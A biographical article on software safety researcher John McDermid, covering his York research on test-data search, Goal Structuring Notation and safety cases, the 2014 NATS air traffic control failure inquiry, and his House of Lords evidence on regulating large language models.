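# The career of John McDermid in software safety and autonomy assurance

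## Education, early work on safety-critical software and the York professorship

John McDermid is a British computer scientist who works on the safety of software and of autonomous systems (those that make and carry out decisions without continuous human control). He has been Professor of Software Engineering at the University of York since 1987 and directs its Centre for Assuring Autonomy. According to the University of York, he has also held the Lloyd's Register Foundation Chair of Safety since January 2024. The Foundation is a charity that gives the centre grants.

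Software controls aircraft engines, medical devices and, increasingly, vehicles. Most of McDermid's career concerns the practical problem of judging whether there is good enough reason to trust such software before it goes into service.

### From Malvern to York

McDermid took his first degree at Cambridge and then joined the Ministry of Defence as a research scientist. *Design and use of comflex* (McDermid, 1980) lists his address as RSRE, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a ministry laboratory at Malvern. Comflex was a packet switch, a device that receives data in short labelled blocks and forwards each one to the right machine. It linked computers to one another and to equipment such as file stores, as part of Flex, a distributed computer system that RSRE was producing.

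Conventional packet switches ran their control algorithms in software. McDermid's design put the most important ones into hardware, so Comflex could carry data as fast as a magnetic disc supplied it. This made it practical for a computer to keep its files on a disc elsewhere in the local network. The paper dealt with speed, not safety, and won the Heaviside Premium of the Institution of Electrical Engineers.

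McDermid received his PhD from the University of Birmingham in 1981. The earliest item listed on his page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is a conference paper from the same year on checkpointing and error recovery in distributed systems. Checkpointing means saving a copy of a system's state at intervals so that the system can return to the last good copy after a fault. This is harder with several computers, because when one machine returns to its saved copy, another may already have acted on a message that the first machine, in its restored state, has not yet sent.

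He then spent five years in the software industry. In 1986 he published a paper on software measurement with Barbara Kitchenham. A 1987 article covered formal methods, which use mathematics to specify what a program must do so that engineers can try to prove that it does it. Also in 1987, he and J. P. Mocek described how they had built the controller for a model lift from a formal specification. He took up the York chair that year, and at York he set up the High Integrity Systems Engineering (HISE) research group.

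### Safety-critical software and the limits of testing

In a December 2025 interview for the University of York's *Staff Spotlight*, McDermid placed his first safety work "around 40 years ago", which would be in the mid-1980s, shortly before or after his move to York. He recalled that at about the same time he applied static analysis to a 5,000-line program and investigated the fatal failure of a computer-controlled medical device. He did not name the program or the device.

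Safety-critical software is software whose failure could kill or injure people. Whether code is safety-critical depends on how it is used. The same clock-reading code is safety-critical in a pump that times a patient's dose, but not in a spreadsheet. Software causes harm through the equipment it controls, so assessing the pump's safety means examining the valve, the nurse and the patient as well as the code.

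Testing cannot show that a program is correct for every input, because testers can try only a sample of the possible inputs to most programs. A program that reads a single 32-bit number has 2^32 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, and a test rig that runs a million tests a second would get through them in about 72 minutes. If the program reads two such numbers, there are 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and the same rig would need about 585,000 years. Real control software reads many more values than two, and its response often depends on what it read earlier, so a complete test would also have to cover sequences of inputs.

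Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, avoids part of this difficulty. Suppose one line of a program divides by speed − 250, and the speed can be anywhere from 0 to 400. A tester finds the fault only if one of the tests uses a speed of 250. An analysis tool can work with the whole range at once. It calculates that the divisor lies between −250 and 150 and, because that range includes zero, reports a possible division by zero.

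The method can raise false alarms. An earlier line may already rule out a speed of 250 in a way the tool cannot follow, and an engineer then has to spend time dismissing the warning. Studying the code alone also cannot reveal that the requirement itself contains the wrong number. A careful person can still read five thousand lines, roughly a hundred printed pages, from end to end, but much of the later software in McDermid's field is far too large for that.

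Test results and analysis reports are therefore evidence, and someone still has to explain what they show together. Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a required property such as safety, and also the work of establishing that confidence. A team that feels sure of its program but cannot show good grounds for that confidence does not have assurance.

Engineers set out those grounds in a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For the dosing pump, the argument might be that an overdose can happen only if the software miscalculates or the valve sticks open. Engineers would then use analysis and tests of the code to assess the risk of miscalculation, and failure records to assess the valve. If an overdose could happen in a third way that nobody thought of, the argument fails however good the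 evidence is. The setting matters too, since a pump that is acceptable on a ward, with a nurse nearby, may not be acceptable in a patient's home. An investigation into a death has to find out which step of the argument was wrong, or whether anyone had worked through it at all.

McDermid told the interviewer that safety cases had become much more widespread over his four decades in the field, and that engineers in many countries now use York's Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to draw them as diagrams. He called safety-critical software "a good strategic choice for a research career" because systems kept growing more complex and gaining authority, which created new problems.

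### A search for test data

Because testers can try only a sample of inputs, they need a rule for choosing it. Many software development standards require structural coverage, meaning that the tests must together exercise specified parts of the code, such as every branch. This requires far fewer tests than covering every input or every route through the code. A program with thirty independent yes-or-no decisions in a row has 2^30 routes, more than a billion, but only sixty branch outcomes. The work is in finding inputs that together reach all sixty.

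In 1998, Nigel Tracey, John Clark, Keith Mander and McDermid, all in York's computer science department, showed in *An Automated Framework for Structural Test-Data Generation* how a computer could do that work. They had a commercial reason as well as a safety one, because testing, they wrote, typically accounts for at least half the cost of developing software.

If a branch runs only when speed, a 16-bit number, equals 250, a generator that picks values at random has one chance in 65,536 of reaching it on each try. A miss gives no indication of how close the value was, because 249 fails just as 9,000 does. Tracey and colleagues measured that distance by inserting calls into the program that calculated how far each relevant condition was from going the required way. For an equality, the score is zero if the two values match, and otherwise the gap between them plus a constant, K. An input of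 200 scores 50 + K, 240 scores 10 + K, and 250 scores 0. The search moves towards lower scores and stops at zero.

The constant K keeps the score above zero when an input fails a condition by no margin, as when the speed is exactly 250 and the condition is "speed is less than 250". If two conditions must both hold, their scores are added, but if either is enough, the lower score is used. A true-or-false value scores either 0 or K, so there are no intermediate scores to guide the search.

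With one simple equality, a search could move the input a little at a time and keep every change that lowered the score. In real programs, the score doesn't fall so steadily. If a program calculates speed from a sensor reading, one reading might give 240, the readings on either side 235 and 238, and the reading that gives 250 might be far away. A search that accepts only lower scores would get stuck at 240.

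The York team used simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse score because doing so can lead to a better one later. A setting called the temperature controls how often this happens. In the standard form of the method, the chance of accepting a score that is worse by d at temperature T is e^(−d/T). A step that worsens the score by 10 therefore has about a 61% chance of being accepted when T is 20, but less than a 1% chance when T has cooled to 2. As a result, the search explores widely at first and narrows as the temperature falls. It ends when it reaches a score of zero or freezes, and the tool then moves to the next branch.

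The same search method can serve other kinds of test if the score is changed. To test a condition such as X < 42 at its boundary, the authors added a term that favours values of X close to 42. To look for crashes, they scored inputs by how close they came to causing one, and such a search would target the division by speed − 250. They also looked for inputs that break the assumptions behind a reused component, which matters when engineers move old code into a new system.

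Their trials used Ada 95 programs of 20 to 200 lines. In all but one program, the search covered every branch in 2 to 35 seconds. In the exception, 48 of 50 attempts succeeded, and slower cooling fixed the other two. When a program contained a fault that could make it crash, the search found an input that exposed the fault within 17 seconds. Random generation was up to ten thousand times less efficient on the same problems. These results were strong, but the test programs were easy. The longest was one twenty-fifth the size of the program McDermid had analysed in the 1980s. They called the evaluation preliminary and put gathering more evidence first on their list of further work.

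They also cautioned that an unsuccessful search does not prove the program correct, "only that the search failed". They did think that a long, directed search for one particular fault, if it found nothing, allowed somewhat more confidence in the software. This is a small assurance argument, and its strength depends on how good the search was, which they admitted was hard to judge for arbitrary code because the method relies on chance.

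McDermid's contribution to the work is difficult to identify. He was the last of the four authors, and they did not say who did what. The other three, Tracey, Clark and Mander, had already presented the general framework in *Automated Program Flaw Finding using Simulated Annealing* (1998), and Tracey had been writing on the subject as a doctoral student in 1997. Outside York, the idea of generating test data by running the program and searching goes back to 1976. CONVERSE, the project that funded the 1998 paper, connects it with safety-critical engineering. A 1999 paper by McDermid, Tracey, Clark and two others presents CONVERSE as a development process for engine controllers.

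Each year the International Conference on Automated Software Engineering (ASE) selects influential papers from about fifteen years earlier, and ASE's *Most Influencial Papers* lists the York paper as one of two choices for 2013. The prize reflects researchers' judgement of the research and doesn't show how many companies adopted the technique.

### Head of department, publications and honours

McDermid ran York's computer science department twice, from 2006 to 2012 and from 2016 to 2017, according to the University of York's *Professor John McDermid*. In 2006 he took over from Alan Burns, a specialist in real-time systems with whom he had written papers on safety in the 1990s.

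He kept publishing throughout, though counts of his papers vary by date and source. Rapita Systems, a software company, credited him with over 370 papers when he became its chairman in January 2014. The university's profile, which dates from October 2019 or later, gives a total of about 450. On 13 November 2025 dblp listed 60 journal articles and 113 conference papers under his name, but its record is incomplete and omits the Comflex paper, for example.

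His main honours came between 2002 and 2010. The Royal Academy of Engineering elected him a Fellow in 2002, when he was a vice president of the British Computer Society. Election is by invitation only, and the University of York's *Honour for University Academic* (2002) describes the academy as honouring the country's most distinguished engineers. He is also a fellow of the British Computer Society and the Institution of Engineering and Technology.

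In December 2009 the defence technology company QinetiQ made him an Honorary Fellow. According to the University of York's *York academics awarded prestigious industry fellowships* (2009), the scheme is for leaders in their field who have had a long and meritorious involvement with the technical side of QinetiQ's business.

McDermid received the OBE days later, in the 2010 New Year Honours. University of York (2010) described his research as concerned with high-integrity computer systems, which engineers must show, to a demanding standard, to behave as required. The official citation in The London Gazette's *New Year Honours* (2009) reads "For services to the Defence Industry", with no mention of computing or safety. In the same list, Andrew Herbert, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, received an OBE for services to computer science.

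## The York research group, its industrial centres and the safety argument

At York, McDermid built close ties between HISE and companies that had to put safety-critical software into service. British Aerospace, now BAE Systems, backed the Dependable Computing Systems Centre from 1991, and Rolls-Royce followed in 1993 with a University Technology Centre in Systems and Software Engineering. From 1998 to 2006, McDermid led a defence and aerospace partnership on high-integrity real-time systems, which must give the right answer within a fixed time.

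### The Rolls-Royce centre

Rolls-Royce has no large research laboratory of its own and relies on a network of university centres for new technology. The National Centre for Universities and Business described the network about two decades after it began. A senior academic leads each centre, and a Rolls-Royce business unit, usually an engineering team that wants the technology for a product, "owns" it. The company funds the centre through rolling five-year contracts with jointly agreed research targets, and the centre can add public grants. The university normally takes an idea as far as laboratory trials, and Rolls-Royce then pays for the large, expensive demonstrators.

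McDermid was still directing the York centre when he and Tim Kelly published their work on maintaining safety cases, between 1999 and 2001, so he ran it for at least six years.

The centre worked on a new kind of engine controller. Controllers had traditionally used one central computer, with a separate cable to every sensor and actuator. A distributed controller spreads the work over several processors that share a data cable, which saves weight and money. Regulators look hard at unfamiliar designs like this one, so before anyone had designed the controller in detail, Kelly, Bate and colleagues worked out in *Building a Preliminary Safety Case* how they would argue that it was safe. McDermid was the third of the four authors, and Rolls-Royce paid for the work.

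Their target was no more than one intolerable failure in a million flight hours. Testing alone could hardly show that they had met it. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, a team needs about three million hours without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the target. That would take some 340 years on a single test rig, so they had to build the argument from smaller claims.

For parts that wear out or break, the authors planned to combine component failure rates in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could lead to a dangerous failure. Three processors would calculate each output, and a voting device would compare the results and restart any processor whose result differed. This would not protect against a design mistake, because all three processors would share it. The authors relied mainly on two other safeguards against design mistakes, the strictest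 development process in civil aviation's software standard and a mathematical analysis of whether every task would finish on time.

The exercise gave the designers a list of conditions that any version of the controller would have to meet. One was a limit on recovery time after a fault, since a second fault during recovery would be more dangerous. Kelly and colleagues reported that they were more confident that the controller, which was still only a design, could eventually pass certification.

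### A prize, and two national programmes

In November 1996 the University of York won a Queen's Anniversary Prize for its computer science, particularly for passing technology to industry. According to the university's announcement, *University wins Queen's Award* (1996), its share of industry-sponsored research in the field was about 20%, the largest of any British university. The Royal Anniversary Trust, which runs the prizes, also cited the department's research income from British industry in *University of York*. The prize honoured the whole department, but according to McDermid's author biography in a 2003 journal article, the BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce centres were significant factors in the award.

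In 2008 McDermid became technical director of the Software Systems Engineering Initiative, a Ministry of Defence programme on safety-critical and other high-integrity software. BAE Systems led the programme. He was also one of two co-directors of Large-scale Complex IT Systems, a British research initiative.

### From prose to goal structures

HISE's best-known idea is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Before it, engineers wrote the argument in a safety case almost entirely as narrative text. *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, which the University of York submitted to the 2014 national assessment of research, describes those texts as unclear, badly structured and hard to follow. They were also hard to update. For example, a safety case might state on page 40 that a controller responds in time, and cite an analysis in another volume that was based on a particular processor. An engineer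 who later changed the processor would have no easy way to find the claim that depended on it.

The York group worked on the problem in two publicly funded projects called ASAM (A Safety Argument Manager). They first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work, which divided everyday arguments into a claim, the facts behind it and the rule that connects the two. Industrial users also wanted to view an argument at several levels of detail, so the group borrowed this feature from a branch of software engineering in which designers break a broad goal into smaller ones.

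McDermid's 1994 paper, *Support for safety cases and safety arguments using SAM*, came out of this work. SAM was the project's software tool. According to the university, the paper was one of the first to present and illustrate goal structures, but it did not define each symbol precisely. A 1995 paper by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, *Safety Case Development*, proposed a goal-based notation to address the structural problems of industrial safety cases. Early users, including Rolls-Royce, had promising results but applied the idea inconsistently.

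Kelly had arrived in 1994 as McDermid's research student. His doctoral thesis defined GSN's symbols precisely and gave engineers a step-by-step method for using them, and it became the usual reference for the notation. He was a professor when he left York in 2019. McDermid wrote with him on reusable argument patterns and on maintenance, but Kelly was the notation's main developer.

### A small goal structure

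The definitions in the table follow the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional body. The example uses invented figures and covers a small part of the safety case for an engine controller that must cut the fuel if a shaft spins too fast.

| Element and shape | What it holds | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (rectangle) | A claim | G1: The controller cuts the fuel within 40 milliseconds of an overspeed |
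| Strategy (parallelogram) | How the goals below support the goal above | S1: Argue from code analysis and from testing |
| Solution (circle) | A reference to evidence | Sn1: Timing analysis report. Sn2: Test results |
| Context (rounded rectangle) | Information that sets the scope or meaning of a claim | C1: Software release 3, running on the current processor |
| Assumption (oval marked A) | A statement the argument relies on without supporting it | A1: The processor manual gives correct instruction times |
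| Justification (oval marked J) | The reason for a claim or strategy | J1: In simulations, the turbine survives if the fuel stops within 40 milliseconds |

S1 has two smaller goals beneath it. The analysis report supports G2, the claim that the longest possible response is 31 milliseconds. The test results support G3, the claim that the longest response in any test was 26 milliseconds. C1 and J1 belong to G1, and A1 belongs to G2. In a full safety case, G1 would be one of many goals beneath a claim that the controller is acceptably safe.

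G2 and G3 differ because the analysis is meant to find the software's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take to run on that processor, including on routes through the code that no test followed.

Drawing the argument doesn't make it true, as SCSC points out in the standard, but it makes particular questions easier to ask. For example, a reviewer can point to A1 and ask who checked the manual.

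### When a piece of evidence changes

A safety case written before a system enters service depends partly on predictions, so some of it will probably need correcting. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid used goal structures to trace what a change affects. In their worked example, someone finds a flaw in the static analysis tool used to check a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The computer has to respond in under 5 seconds. The tool had put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest test took 2.4 seconds.

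The same thing could happen to the engine controller. The engineers would first mark the doubtful evidence, Sn1, with a cross. Sn1 supports G2, and G2 helps to support G1, so both claims would be in doubt. The test results would still be valid, with 14 milliseconds to spare. The engineers could rely on them for a time, but the argument would be weaker because the tests may have missed the slowest case.

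Kelly and McDermid thought the best repair for the reactor was probably to rerun the analysis on a corrected tool, after checking that the assumption about instruction times still held. If the new result for the engine controller were 34 milliseconds, the engineers would restate G2 and replace the report, and G1 would still be supported. If it were 43 milliseconds, G1 would lose that support, and they would have to speed up the software, restrict how the engine is used, or justify a longer limit.

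A new processor would weaken the safety argument more. The processor is part of C1, a context that applies to everything below its goal, so the change would call both the analysis and the tests into doubt. Two kinds of evidence help when one fails, but much less when a single change undermines both.

The tracing rules deliberately flag everything a change might affect, and an engineer then decides which of those items are affected. Kelly and McDermid recommended recording why each claim was judged unaffected, so that later engineers could check the decision. They found the method impractical by hand for anything but trivial examples, and built it into version 4 of SAM.

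Somebody still has to notice that something has changed. Kelly and McDermid gave the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab. If it sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it without thinking, and a safety case that relies on their reacting to it becomes wrong, although nobody has altered the train. The diagram can also miss links between pieces of evidence, such as when a fault tree uses failure rates from a separate study.

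### Adoption, and the £100 billion claim

According to the university's 2014 account, air traffic management, military aerospace and defence adopted GSN first, from the mid-1990s, followed by offshore oil, medical devices, railways, space and cars. Adelard, a company that sells software for drawing the diagrams, reported that 75% of British military aircraft had a safety case based on GSN. The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) is direct evidence for at least one of them, the RAF's Tornado jet, and has an annex that teaches readers the notation. With York's support, a group of companies and other users published the first edition of the GSN standard in 2011.

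York also spread its methods by teaching. It has run a master's degree in safety-critical systems engineering since 1995, and 666 people from 111 organisations took its short courses between 2013 and 2020.

The University of York made the largest claim, that HISE's research had influenced projects and products worth more than £100 billion in total, in *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, its submission to the 2021 assessment. The submission covers much more than GSN. It credits McDermid as lead author of Defence Standard 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's standard on safety management, and Kelly with drafting the safety case guidance in ISO 26262, the international standard for electronics and software in cars.

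The £100 billion figure, which doesn't measure accidents avoided, comes from a document York wrote to show assessors that its research mattered. The university did not show how it calculated the total. In a supporting letter, the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory valued the defence projects affected at about £20 billion a year, which alone would exceed £100 billion within the period. That estimate counts the full value of the projects, so a £2 billion aircraft programme would add £2 billion to such a total whether York's methods reshaped its design or only the layout of its safety case.

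### Nimrod and the criticism of safety cases

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

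Haddon-Cave returned to the subject in a speech to nuclear engineers, which he published as *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said that 40% of the risks in the Nimrod safety case, including the fatal one, had never been properly closed off. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case. He also complained about military safety cases in general, saying that consultants who might never have seen an aircraft produced piles of paper and outsized GSN charts and charged heavily for them.

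He had two objections to GSN itself. The diagram starts from the claim that the system is safe, so the people drawing it can look only for evidence that supports it. The charts also grow too big. He had seen some that were yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

Haddon-Cave treats McDermid and Kelly as allies in his account. They had advised that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, since no system is absolutely safe, and should point out where more work is needed. For an old aircraft, they thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case its designers ought to have written decades earlier. They thought engineers should look for hazards in the aircraft as it was currently flown. Haddon-Cave shared these concerns and recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", but he didn't want to abolish them and still considered them invaluable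 when used properly.

Kelly had published a similar warning in 2008, the year before the review. His article *Are Safety Cases Working?* listed seven traps, including safety cases that explain away known defects and documents that nobody opens again. Another was the "illusion of pictures", in which a large coloured diagram makes people more confident than its argument justifies.

GSN can't identify hazards that nobody has thought of, and the example in SCSC's standard assumes that engineers have identified them all. Kelly, his York colleague Richard Hawkins and two co-authors later proposed a partial remedy, in which engineers would write a separate argument for why the evidence should be trusted. In the engine example, they would have to show that the timing tool was reliable and that the analysts had examined the right release of the software. The university's 2021 submission presents this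 as an answer to weaknesses that the Nimrod inquiry found. The separate argument would help with poor evidence, but much less with a failure to act on a known risk.

The size of the paperwork is a separate problem. The McDermid Square, named after him and included in the 2007 edition of the defence safety standard, relates the amount of argument and evidence to how new the problem and the solution are. A familiar solution to a familiar problem needs the least, while a new solution to a new problem needs the most, along with more independent checking.

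It is still unclear whether safety cases make systems safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three members of HISE, concluded that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. Most of the support they found came from interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. They took seriously the American safety researcher Nancy Leveson's warning that people who set out to argue that a system is safe may overlook signs that it isn't. Other critics would rather spend the money on detailed rules for each industry.

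Habli and colleagues rejected some objections, such as the belief that engineers only write safety cases at the end of a project. The engine-controller work is a counterexample. They also pointed out that hardly any safety method is supported by good evidence, because serious accidents are rare and no company will develop the same aircraft twice to compare two methods. They suggested following safety cases inside real projects and testing rival explanations of how they help. For example, they hypothesised that a more rigorous argument would make little difference to ordinary aircraft braking software, but would reduce incidents in an unmanned aircraft that taxis itself.

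## Company chairman, failure investigator and government adviser

### Rapita Systems and worst-case execution time

In January 2014 McDermid became chairman of Rapita Systems, a York company whose tools measure how long safety-critical software takes to run. He succeeded Alan Burns, who had chaired the company for its first ten years. He had also succeeded Burns as head of the University of York's computer science department in 2006. *RapiTime*, a submission by the university to the 2021 national assessment of research, names the company's founders in 2004 as Guillem Bernat, Ian Broster, Antoine Colin, Robert Davis and the university. Rapita Systems names only Bernat, Broster and Colin.

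The company grew out of a European project in which Bernat, Colin, Burns and Stefan Petters studied worst-case execution time. They tried a prototype tool on an Audi drive-by-wire system, and Audi's interest led them to start the business. McDermid is not among the researchers the university credits with the method.

Engineers already had two ways to estimate the worst case. They could time the whole program during tests, but this usually gave too low a figure because the tests might never follow the slowest route. They could also calculate the time from the code and a model of the processor. Modern processors use shortcuts, such as keeping recently used data close at hand, which make an accurate model expensive to build, and each new processor needs its own model. The York team combined the two methods by timing short stretches of code on the real processor, then analysing the program's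 structure to work out which stretches could follow one another in a single run.

Suppose a program has two parts, which take 40 and 15 microseconds in one test and 10 and 60 in another. The longest measured run is 70 microseconds, but if both parts can be slow in the same run, the program could take 40 + 60 = 100. It could therefore miss an 80-microsecond deadline by 20 microseconds, even though every test run finished with at least 10 to spare.

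The analysis also has to rule out combinations that cannot happen. If one part is slow only while an engine is starting and the other only at full power, the estimate of 100 microseconds is too high, and the company might pay for a faster processor it doesn't need. The tests also have to include each part's slowest run. If the second part can take 90 microseconds in a processor state that no test produced, the estimate is too low. The university's statement that the method avoids the drawbacks of both older approaches is therefore slightly overstated.

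Danlaw, a car electronics company based in Michigan, bought Rapita in 2016. McDermid was still chairman on 8 November 2023, according to *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing at which he spoke. By then, Rapita had used its measuring technology in other tools, including one that records which parts of the code a set of tests has run. The University of York reported that one aircraft-controls project needed 2 test runs with Rapita's tools, down from 15.

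### The air traffic control failure of December 2014

On 12 December 2014, controllers at Swanwick in Hampshire, who manage high-level air traffic over England and Wales, lost the computer system that supplied their flight information. The Civil Aviation Authority and NATS, the company that runs the service, set up an enquiry under Sir Robert Walmsley, a former head of defence procurement. McDermid was the only academic on the eight-member panel. *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) traced the failure to a programming mistake from the 1990s.

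The server that failed sends each workstation the data its controller needs, using an identifier it gives to every controller and supervisor role. The system could have up to 193 of these roles, of which at most 151 were civil and the rest military. One check in the software used the civil limit of 151 when it should have used 193. The mistake did no harm while no more than 151 roles were in use.

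On 11 December NATS brought in extra military roles, and the next day the total reached 153 for the first time. The system still worked, because the faulty check mattered only when a workstation entered "Watching Mode", which displays a copy of another workstation's data. NATS had decided in 1998 that controllers didn't need this mode and had told them not to use it, but had left it in the software. The button for signing off was next to the buttons for selecting and opening sectors of airspace, so controllers entered the mode by accident a few times a week. One had done so earlier that day without causing a failure. When it happened again at 14:44, the server built a 153-entry table, the check rejected it, and the program reported an error.

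The designers had made the server shut down after an error of this kind, because a mismatch between server and workstation could show a controller the wrong data. A backup server took over, and the workstation resent its unfinished commands, including the request to enter Watching Mode. The backup was running the same software, so it built the same table and shut down too. Resending commands makes sense after a hardware fault in the first server, but it does not help when both servers have the same software fault. McDermid and his co-authors had recognised the same weakness in their three-processor engine controller.

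Controllers kept aircraft safely separated by coordinating more of the traffic by voice and by hand. They also stopped departures from London, and soon afterwards from European airports whose flights would cross the affected airspace. Service resumed at 15:49, but the last restriction was not lifted until 20:30. NATS counted 353 delayed flights, about 150 cancellations and up to 20 diversions, affecting about 65,000 passengers in total. Its upper estimate, including knock-on delays, was 230,000 passengers.

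NATS could not have found the mistake earlier by testing every combination, because its test laboratory had 83 workstations with five modes each. A test aimed at the limit in the faulty check would have been much more practical, but the testers chose a realistic set-up with 146 roles, five below that limit. The panel thought that people reading the code had a better chance of finding the mistake. Reviewers had inspected that part of the program and found other faults, and in 1996 NATS had fixed a similar problem nearby that had also brought down both servers.

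Walmsley and colleagues judged the development process thorough and professional. They put the rate of known faults in recently written or changed server code at about two per 10,000 lines, comparable with good safety-critical software. If that rate held across the whole system, its two million lines would contain about 400 faults. They concluded that nobody should assume complex software is free of faults, and that designers should plan for the ones they haven't found.

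An article in The Conversation was less forgiving. Its author, who disclosed that McDermid was a colleague of many years, questioned the panel's independence because it included senior officials from NATS, the Civil Aviation Authority and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic body. The author also compared the mistake to one that first-year programming students learn to avoid, and argued that static analysis tools of the 1990s could have found it. This technical criticism is strong, because a tool given the maximum of 193 roles could have warned that they would not fit in a table meant for 151. The panel itself asked NATS to consider whether modern static analysis would be worth the cost.

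McDermid later used the failure to argue for designing systems so that engineers can diagnose faults quickly. He told the Communications and Digital Committee in 2023 that the designers had found the bug in 45 minutes and had then restarted the system in a way that avoided another failure. In the panel's timeline, however, engineers restored the service after 65 minutes without knowing the cause, and believed they understood it only by 19:00. At 20:45 they discovered that 153 roles were still active, so one more accidental press could have stopped the system again, and a manager ordered them to remove seven.

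His general point still holds after the correction. The system had recorded the controllers' commands and its own errors, and engineers in Britain and the United States could read those records as they worked. Without them, the engineers would have been very unlikely to find one wrong limit in two million lines of code within a few hours.

### Evidence to the House of Lords

The committee was investigating large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked whether developers should have to test them for safety before release. McDermid answered that such testing was "necessary but far from sufficient", because the models can behave in too many ways for tests alone to give confidence.

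He also wanted developers to analyse each use separately. He pointed out that a model which gives good advice on treating sepsis in adults may give bad advice on a children's ward. An average score can hide such problems. If a self-driving car meets 1,000 obstacles, 950 far away and 50 close by, and misses ten of the close ones, it has detected 99% of all the obstacles but only 80% of those that matter most. McDermid used obstacle detection to argue that engineers should first decide what performance each use requires, and then test for it.

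Testing also comes too late to correct a bad idea. He said that most of the unsafe systems he had seen "were bad from the concept stage", and that their developers had built what they meant to build. He described an aerospace standard under which engineers ask at the outset whether a proposed system would be safe, whether available technology can deliver it, and whether anyone knows how to assess it. If no one knows how to assess it, that is a reason to change the design before spending money on it.

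McDermid thought AI developers could borrow several other practices from aviation and similar industries:

- **Safety cases.** Researchers had already begun to apply the method to AI.
- **Redundancy and diversity.** Several components do the same job in different ways, and the system compares their answers. He believed this could work for AI but called it a very ill-explored area.
- **Incident reporting.** Airlines and crews report problems openly, and investigators look for underlying causes before blame. He suggested that some large language models might need a similar database.

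At Swanwick, two identical servers failed in the same way, which shows why diversity matters. Two language models from different companies would be less alike, but they may have been trained on much of the same text, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks. McDermid was particularly worried about plausible but wrong answers, because people are more likely to act on them.

McDermid wanted different rules for different uses. If a fault is easy to notice and a company can put it right by paying compensation, regulators can allow the product onto the market and monitor it. He wanted strict approval before release for uses that could kill, because compensation cannot undo a fatal crash. He wanted monitoring after release in either case, because complex systems behave in ways their designers did not predict.

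Moez Draief, the managing director of Mozilla.ai, put more weight on openness. He argued that when developers publish their models, many more people can examine them, find problems and offer fixes. He also warned that expensive compulsory tests could leave the market to the few companies able to pay for them. McDermid replied that openness doesn't help much if the material is too complex to understand. He would rather know whether a model's training data resembled the cases it would handle in use than look through two billion of its internal numbers.

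The two positions are compatible, because outsiders need both access and the right information. But an example from another witness, Adriano Koshiyama of the auditing company Holistic AI, counts against relying on openness. He said academics had repeatedly found bias in freely available facial recognition software, yet people kept using it and nobody fixed it. McDermid expected independent tests to encourage competition if the results were published and easy to understand, as safety ratings do among carmakers.

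McDermid's starting point on liability was that the manufacturer should be responsible, because these systems are "far too complex to transfer liability to the user". He acknowledged that retraining complicates this. If a hospital adapted a model using its own records and the model then gave dangerous advice, investigators would have to work out whether the fault came from the developer or the hospital. He had been an expert witness and knew how hard it can be to establish cause and effect even in ordinary systems. He suggested that the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, should look at the question.

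He also urged the UK to act before there was international agreement. He said the international bodies for aviation and shipping move very slowly, and he thought Britain balanced innovation and regulation better than other countries. This was the least developed part of his evidence. Many of the leading models come from abroad. Lord Foster of Bath, who had asked him about acting first, raised the question of liability for foreign models but deferred it.

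The House of Lords committee published its report, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, in February 2024. The report cites McDermid on several points and repeats his figure of 45 minutes in a footnote. The committee recommended that the government ask the Law Commission to review liability, as he had suggested, and that it not delay action at home while international talks continued. It also noted his view that the fault analysis used in aviation was not yet possible for large language models and should be a research priority. The committee's call for compulsory safety tests of high-risk models is harder to link to him, because it drew on many other witnesses and on American policy.

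### Advisory posts and views on AI policy

McDermid began advising public bodies before he worked on AI. By the time he joined Rapita, he had advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on software safety. He has also held advisory posts with the Health and Safety Executive, the British Standards Institution, the Office for Product Safety and Standards and the Engineering Ethics Committee. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by experts from many countries, listed him among its senior advisers in January 2025.

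The University of York's *Centre Director joins the Department for Transport's College of Experts* (2024) records that in May 2024 McDermid became one of 45 outside specialists in a new group that supports the department's chief scientific adviser. In June 2026 he joined the department's Science Advisory Council, an independent panel that gives strategic advice and challenges its thinking. The University of York's *John McDermid appointed to Department for Transport's Science Advisory Council* (2026) quotes him as wanting robust regulation of automation in transport. He was already working on policy for self-driving vehicles with the department and for autonomous ships with the International Maritime Organisation, the United Nations body for shipping.

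The British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth through AI, in January 2025. McDermid, in *Where next for the AI Opportunities Action Plan?*, welcomed it and proposed improvements in six areas:

1. **Location and power.** Spread the planned AI Growth Zones across the country, and consider small nuclear reactors for data centres that cannot get renewable power.
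2. **Data.** Negotiate data-sharing agreements with other governments, so that British companies can build systems suited to foreign markets, and help companies within an industry to share data.
3. **Skills.** Train people in all walks of life to use AI well, and cut the high cost of bringing in staff and students from overseas.
4. **Regulators.** Give them more expertise and money, and help them to agree on common approaches.
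5. **Assurance.** Pay for methods and tools over several years, because short projects end before developers have adopted the results.
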